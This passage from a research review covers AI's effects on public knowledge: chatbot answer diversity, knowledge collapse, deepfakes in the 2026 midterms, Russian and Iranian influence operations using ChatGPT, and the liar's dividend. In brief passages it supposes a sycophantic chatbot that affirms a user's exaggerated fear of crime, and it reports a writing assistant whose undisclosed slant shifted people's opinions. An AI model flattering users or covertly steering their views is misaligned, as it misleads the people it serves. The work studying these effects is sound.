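Here p is the share of all claims that belong to one group, and the sum runs over all the groups. If a chatbot makes four claims equally often, the formula gives 4. If it makes one of them 85 percent of the time and the others 5 percent each, the formula gives 1.8, so its answers are slightly less varied than if it made two claims equally often.

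Samples also have to be equally complete. A thousand claims may cover nearly everything a repetitive model would produce but only a small part of what a varied one would. The team therefore estimated what share of each system's range its sample had captured, and cut the more complete samples down to match.

Newer models generally gave more varied answers than older ones, in every family except Alibaba's Qwen. GPT-5 had the highest average score of any model, at 2,621. The top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110, or 18.7 percent higher. The true gap is probably larger, because the sample of search results was less complete. Letting models read search results before answering raised their average score from about 940 to about 1,600.

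The scores describe the variety a large population would see collectively, since no individual reads 40 web pages about the Berlin Wall or asks a chatbot about it in 200 ways. Someone who normally clicks on a single link might well find more variety in a chatbot's answer, but a million people who click on different links will collectively see more variety than a million who ask GPT-5.

The average also doesn't show whose knowledge the answers include. Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia. For five countries, the claims matched the English version significantly better than the local-language version. For the other three, neither version matched significantly better. The team asked its questions in English, so a user asking in Korean or Arabic might get different claims.

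### Fewer errors or fewer alternatives

A less varied set of answers could be better or worse, depending on which claims it leaves out. Suppose a web search about the causes of a war returns ten claims equally often. Historians still defend six of them, and the other four are plain mistakes.

| | Claims historians defend | Mistakes | Variety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Chatbot that leaves out mistakes | 6 | 0 | 6 |
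| Chatbot that leaves out unpopular views | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The formula doesn't measure whether claims are true, so the two chatbots get the same score even though one has improved on the search results and the other has ruined them. A chatbot that made up a new cause of the war in every answer would score higher than any of them.

This affects the comparison between GPT-5 and Google, because the web contains many mistakes and some of its extra variety must consist of them. Wright and colleagues also found that small models give more varied answers than large ones. They suspect that large models have memorised more text and so repeat themselves. But small models also tend to make more mistakes, which would raise their variety scores too. Mistakes are less likely to explain the improvement over time, since newer models have generally become more accurate.

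*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids part of the problem by setting tasks with many correct answers, such as writing a story about a well-known chemist or proving that there are infinitely many primes. Models kept returning to a few famous names and familiar proofs. Even when explicitly prompted for variety, they produced on average only between 1.9 and 4 different valid names in ten attempts. The missing chemists were also correct answers, so chatbots evidently lose valid alternatives as well as mistakes. However, different models favoured different names and proofs, so people who use several chatbots would recover some of what each leaves out.

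Chemists and prime numbers are not politically contested. To measure the variety that matters for public debate, specialists would have to sort claims about a subject into mistaken, settled and still disputed, then count how many of the disputed ones appear in chatbots' answers. They would sometimes sort claims wrongly. In March 2020, a specialist who followed official advice would have marked "the coronavirus is airborne" as mistaken. But without some such sorting, a low variety score could mean either that the public is seeing fewer mistaken claims or that it is seeing fewer disputed ones.

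### Writing with the same assistant

People who use chatbots to write may also start to sound alike. In an experiment published in 2024, Vishakh Padmakumar and He He had people write argumentative essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further on raters' preferences. Essays written with InstructGPT resembled one another more than essays written without help, but those written with GPT-3 did not. The sentences people wrote themselves were no less varied, so the similarity came from the text InstructGPT supplied. Training on raters' preferences may therefore have made the model's suggestions less varied, although both models are now very old.

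AI writing assistants can make people's opinions more alike, as well as their writing. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant whose suggestions favoured one answer, without being told so. They argued for that answer more often and were more likely to agree with it in a survey afterwards. People who all use an assistant with the same slant could therefore come to agree more without being better informed.

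### The knowledge collapse argument

Some researchers fear that these losses could compound. Chatbots' answers favour common ideas over rare ones. Because the answers are quick and cheap, people rely on them and consult fewer original sources. They then write less that is new and repeat the chatbots' version. Later models are trained on this narrower record and give even narrower answers. Andrew Peterson, who calls the result knowledge collapse, simulated people who could either investigate the full range of ideas or pay less for an AI summary of the middle of that range. When the summary was 20 percent cheaper, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times as far from the truth as when both options cost the same.

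A simpler calculation shows which assumption most affects the result. Suppose minority views make up 20 percent of what people have written on a subject, and are half as common in a chatbot's output as in the text it learned from. Suppose also that chatbots write half of all new text, people write the other half, and the next model learns from all of it. People may repeat the mix of views they have read, or they may go on investigating and keep minority views at 20 percent of what they write.

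| Model generation | Minority share if people repeat what they read | Minority share if people keep investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 13.3% |

Minority views almost disappear in the middle column. In the last column they become rarer but then stay at about 13 percent, even though the chatbot is just as biased towards common views. Chatbots that simplify therefore cause collapse only if people also stop looking for information themselves.

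A 2026 model by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar concerns that decision. In the model, a good choice requires both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. Someone who works out a problem herself learns about her own situation and adds a little to general knowledge. Accurate personal advice from an AI saves her the effort, but she then adds nothing to general knowledge. If the advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their own efforts, general knowledge eventually disappears. Better advice can therefore leave society worse off in the long run, even though each person was right to take it. This collapse is less likely if people have better ways to share and pool what they find.

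Some evidence suggests that people contribute less in public. Activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites where the chatbot was less available or less useful. But some of the missing questions may have been ones that others had already answered many times. Wright and colleagues also found that variety rose between late 2022 and 2025, whereas a collapse already under way would have reduced it.

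Several things could break the loop. In experiments, models trained only on earlier models' output lose rare material first, but the damage is much smaller if developers keep the original human text and add to it. Chatbots that search the web can recover what their training left out, though Wright and colleagues warn that this benefit could vanish if AI text comes to dominate the web. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) supports relying on a range of models rather than one. The economists' model also assumes that only people add to general knowledge, which becomes less true as AI systems do their own research.

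That last way around the problem is less useful for facts about local politics. Someone still has to attend the council meeting, ask the mayor about the contract and publish the reply, and a newspaper needs readers or subscribers to pay for that work. If a town's residents ask a chatbot instead and the paper closes, later questions about the town will fall into a data void.

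## Whether generated content spreads fear and doubt

Content generators can affect people who never talk to a chatbot, because other people publish the output. For example, a fabricated video of election workers burning ballots might convince viewers that the workers had destroyed votes. It might frighten viewers even if they half suspected it was fake. And after learning that it was fake, they might dismiss genuine footage of a fire at a polling station. A remedy for one of these harms can make another worse, because people who avoid being fooled by believing nothing they see are also hard to inform.

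### Who believes a fake

Most people can't reliably spot a good fake. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which people did little better than chance at telling generated faces from real ones, and rated the generated faces as more trustworthy. The political scientists Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested deepfakes, which are AI-made recordings or images of real people doing or saying things they never did. Their deepfake videos convinced nearly half of American viewers that an invented political scandal had happened. A written headline or an audio recording about the same scandal convinced about as many, so video may add less to a lie's credibility than its realism suggests.

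Fakes made little visible difference to elections in 2024. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from that year and found that half were not meant to deceive. They judged that people could have made content similar to the deceptive half cheaply without AI. The best-known American case was a phone call in January 2024 that imitated Joe Biden's voice and discouraged Democrats from voting in New Hampshire's primary. The fact-checking site PolitiFact reported that a street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. It considers the case notable partly because nobody repeated it. Two prominent false stories that autumn, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief, did not need AI to spread.

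### Advertising in the 2026 midterms

Two years later, AI had become an ordinary campaign tool. *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) reports 164 political advertisements made or enhanced with AI by early September, up from 33 in May. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports 220 by mid-October, with at least $137 million spent on them. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) describes that later total as more than 3,000 times the amount spent in 2024. That multiple implies only about $60,000 in 2024, so almost any substantial spending would have looked like a very large increase.

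These counts are probably too low. The Wesleyan team finds AI advertisements through news reports, disclaimers and its own coders, and 69 percent of those it had found by September carried no AI disclaimer. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) describes a Republican advertisement in which AI-generated versions of New York's governor and New York City's mayor walk through a park and have a conversation that makes both look bad. The advertisement didn't mention AI, although New York law requires campaigns to disclose its use.

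Disclosing that content is fake might not remove its effect. The psychologists Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing and warned them that it was fake. Some of those who accepted the warning still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt.

An advertisement like the one in New York can also work without deceiving anyone. Republican campaigns and their allies produced more than 80 percent of the advertisements in the October count. AI let them show opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). Daniel Schiff, who tracks political deepfakes, told PolitiFact that those from 2024 seemed quite effective at stirring up partisan animosity, though he was describing a pattern in the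 material rather than measuring its effect on viewers. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, hostile posts on X made people slightly colder towards the other party, and hostile paid advertisements would presumably do the same.

*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) notes that James Talarico won a Senate seat in Texas despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms. Republicans ran most of the AI advertisements and lost badly across the country. These results rule out a decisive advantage, but not a smaller effect. Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes, and Republicans might have lost by more without their advertisements. A better test would compare similar places that did and did not receive the advertisements, as DellaVigna and Kaplan did for Fox News.

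### What the lack of a known case can show

The Ash Center knew of no standout case by late October 2026, but how reassuring that is depends on how likely researchers were to notice one.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that deepfakes misled a substantial group of voters. If researchers would have had a 90 percent chance of noticing, finding nothing lowers that probability to 9 percent. If they would have had only a 30 percent chance, it falls only to 41 percent. A 90 percent chance of detection seems reasonable for a public video of a famous candidate, whose staff would denounce it within hours, but 30 percent is closer to the truth for a voice message in a private group, or for a candidate in a local race that no reporter covers. A statement from late October also can't cover fakes that appeared in the last days before the vote.

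The effect of a fake recording on Slovakia's September 2023 election is just as hard to judge. In the recording, which circulated two days before the vote, the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the election. His party came second to one that had led most polls for months. Some commentators concluded that the deepfake had changed the result, but nobody can tell without knowing who heard it, who believed it and how they would otherwise have voted.

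### Russian and Iranian campaigns

Governments and their contractors also use content generators. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind two covert campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Russians ran a front organisation called the Social Research Center, supposedly devoted to the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It hired local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for and who wrote much of its published material themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of the claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

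The Russian operators' biggest success needed little AI. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) recounts that they reported impersonating a Peruvian education authority and tricking schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Many Poles revile Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one event took place. After a Polish report about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's admirers from entering the country. OpenAI considered this the widest-reaching influence operation it had found, because a politician had responded in public. Generated fakes were a minority of the Russians' work, and they used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors.

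The Iranian campaign depended more on AI. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. About a dozen outlets, including one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of these articles. The operators' social media comments got few likes, views or replies. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years earlier an Iranian campaign would have struggled far more to write publishable English.

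OpenAI found that campaigns that placed stories in established outlets reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. This fits Simon and Altay's argument that a trusted source matters more than polished content. Other operators seem to have drawn the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" in Israel.

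Some of this evidence comes from reports by the operators themselves, who had reason to exaggerate. OpenAI caught them taking credit for events they had not caused. OpenAI also can't see campaigns that use another company's model or one the operators have downloaded. And an article's publication doesn't show that its readers changed their minds.

### Episodes of alarm

Fabricated images have caused alarm, usually for a few hours. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media as breaking news, and American share prices dipped by about 0.3 percent before local firefighters denied the story. In October 2025 teenagers began pranking their parents with generated pictures of a strange man inside the family home. Some parents called the police, and forces in the United States and Britain asked people to stop.

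In December 2025, after a small earthquake in north-west England, an apparently AI-generated photograph showed severe damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains for about an hour and a half while it inspected the bridge. The hoax delayed 32 trains.

Network Rail had reason to stop trains even if nobody there was convinced by the photograph. Suppose such a picture has a 1 in 100 chance of being genuine, stopping the trains costs £20,000, and an accident would cost £50 million. The expected cost of letting trains run is £500,000, so the company should stop them even though the picture is almost certainly fake. A fake can therefore disrupt transport and emergency services even when everyone involved doubts it. If fakes arrived every night, managers would have to choose between constant delays and a growing risk of ignoring a real warning.

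The connection with violence is harder to establish. After the murder of three girls in Southport in July 2024, a false claim that the attacker was an asylum seeker helped to provoke riots across England. Anti-immigrant accounts also shared generated images, including one that showed bearded men outside Parliament, one of them holding a knife. But the claim about the attacker was a written rumour, which people could have invented without AI. Nobody can tell from the sequence of events whether the images led anyone to join the riots.

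Evidence about fear consists mainly of episodes like these. Journalists report the hoaxes that frighten people and ignore the thousands that don't, and an episode has no comparison group. Barari and colleagues' experiment measured what people believed and how they felt about politicians, but not whether they were afraid. Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool* only predicted, in February 2026, that people would use deepfakes to frighten voters away from the midterms. Watching generated crime videos every day for years might also gradually lead someone to think the world is more dangerous. Gerbner believed television drama had this effect, though the link he found was weak.

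### Whether chatbots calm people down

A chatbot might reduce fear because it usually answers calmly and can put a danger in proportion. Suppose a woman has seen several videos of burglaries and thinks her home has a 20 percent chance of a break-in this year. If police figures suggest 1 percent, a chatbot that tells her so would correct her belief and probably ease her mind. But a sycophantic chatbot might agree that her neighbourhood is becoming dangerous and offer her more examples of burglaries.

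The nearest controlled evidence comes from medicine. In 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built, with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Among those with anxiety, symptoms fell by nearly a third on average, more than among people on a waiting list. The trial shows that a specialised chatbot can soothe patients, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT makes the public less afraid of crime or war. Costello and colleagues' debunking conversations after the attacks on Trump and Kirk are closer to everyday news, but their main result concerned suspicion of a plot.

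Reducing fear can be harmful. During a hurricane, a reassuring answer based on yesterday's forecast could persuade someone to stay in a house they should leave. An experiment on chatbots and fear would need to ask people how anxious they felt and also compare their estimates of the danger with the actual danger.

### Denying a real recording

Doubt has been easier to test than fear, because researchers can randomly assign people to hear a denial or a warning. The evidence from outside the laboratory is also clearer for doubt than for belief in fakes. Such belief is common in surveys, but researchers have not shown that it has decided an election.

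The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that deepfakes give people caught on genuine recordings. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies the idea to war crimes trials. A commander confronted with a video of himself giving an unlawful order could say that someone had cloned his voice. His claim could help him even if the judges rejected it, presumably because prosecutors would first have to spend time and money proving the video was real.

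Politicians already use this defence. In September 2025 a video showed someone throwing objects out of a White House window. A White House official had told reporters it showed maintenance work, but President Trump said it was probably AI, and added that if something really bad happened he might just have to blame AI.

Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether such denials work in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned about a real politician's scandal, and some then read an invented statement in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. The denial raised support for the politician more than an apology or silence did when people had read about the scandal, but it mostly failed when they had watched a video of it. The denials did not reduce people's general trust in the media.

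It was reassuring that the excuse failed against video, but the team ran the experiments before convincing video generators were widely available. People who have since seen hundreds of generated clips may accept the excuse more readily. When Barari and colleagues asked people to sort real political videos from deepfakes, partisanship made a large difference to how well participants recognised the real videos, but not the fakes. If supporters of each party reject genuine footage that embarrasses their own side, doubt will divide people over the facts as well as reduce trust.

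### Signatures for real recordings

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend, the benefit liars get from claiming that real recordings are fake, as a calculation in which a denial becomes more believable the more common people think fabrication is. Cameras and editing software can add a cryptographic signature that a forger can't copy. This prevents liars from plausibly denying signed recordings, but makes it easier for them to deny unsigned ones.

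Suppose 80 of every 100 damaging recordings are genuine and 20 are fake, and devices start signing 60 of the genuine ones.

| Recordings | Genuine | Fake | Chance that one is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, before signatures | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Signed | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| Unsigned | 20 | 20 | 50% |

If devices signed 70 of the genuine recordings, the chance that an unsigned one was fake would rise to 67 percent. A witness with an old phone would then be less believable. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* points out that the signature can also disappear when someone takes a screenshot or a platform converts the file, so a genuine video could lose its proof as people share it. A valid signature shows how a file was made, but not whether the event in it was staged.

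Chatbots are a poor way to check whether content is AI-generated. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that the chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. Chatbots can also cast doubt on real pictures. In June 2025, California's governor posted newspaper photographs of National Guard soldiers sleeping on floors in Los Angeles, and Grok told users that the photographs were probably from Afghanistan.

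### Warnings that lower trust in everything

Warning people about deepfakes may simply make them reject more of what they see. In two experiments, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found that warnings did not help people tell fake political videos from real ones, but did make them more likely to think that real videos were fake. Emma Hoes and colleagues found a similar problem with fact-checks, media literacy advice and news coverage of misinformation. In experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, these reduced people's belief in false claims but also made them more sceptical of true ones.

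Labelling content as AI-generated can also create doubt. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed nearly 5,000 Americans and Britons headlines with and without the label "AI-generated". The label made people rate headlines as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by humans. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

Training seems to work better than a general warning. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) tested five kinds of training with 1,200 Americans, including written tips, visual examples and a game. The training improved people's ability to distinguish deepfake images from real ones by up to 13 percentage points without reducing trust in real images.

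| | People who believe a real video | People who believe a fake | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| General warning | 55% | 25% | 30 points |
| Training | 70% | 27% | 43 points |

The general warning protects people from fakes only by making them doubt all videos equally. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common fakes are. If 5 of every 100 videos someone watches are fake, the warning stops them from believing 0.75 fakes on average but makes them reject about 14 more real videos.

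*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that election officials worry about AI content undermining trust in elections, and that they regard trust as their most valuable asset. An official who warns voters about fake announcements may also make them doubt a real announcement that a polling station has moved.

### Readers who turned to a newspaper

People who trust the news less may still use it more. Filipe Campante, Ruben Durante and colleagues studied this in a field experiment with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a leading German newspaper. The newspaper showed randomly chosen readers how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Their concern about misinformation rose by 0.3 standard deviations and their trust in news fell by 0.1, including their trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself. Yet they then visited its digital content 2.5 percent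 more often each day. Five months later, 1.1 percent more of them were still subscribers. Their cancellation rate was about a third lower, at roughly two per 100 subscribers instead of three.

The study's explanation is that how much readers trust a source matters less than how much they trust it compared with the alternatives. If readers come to doubt the newspaper a little and anonymous posts a lot, the newspaper becomes more useful to them. The evidence is unusually good because the study recorded what people did over several months, as well as their survey answers.

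But these readers already had a newspaper they trusted. Others might react to the same doubt by returning to a partisan channel or a favourite influencer, and readers with opposite politics would then have fewer sources in common. People in some countries have no widely trusted source to return to. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, notes that little research has examined how the public reacts to deepfakes in fragile states, where trust in institutions is already low and propaganda is intense.
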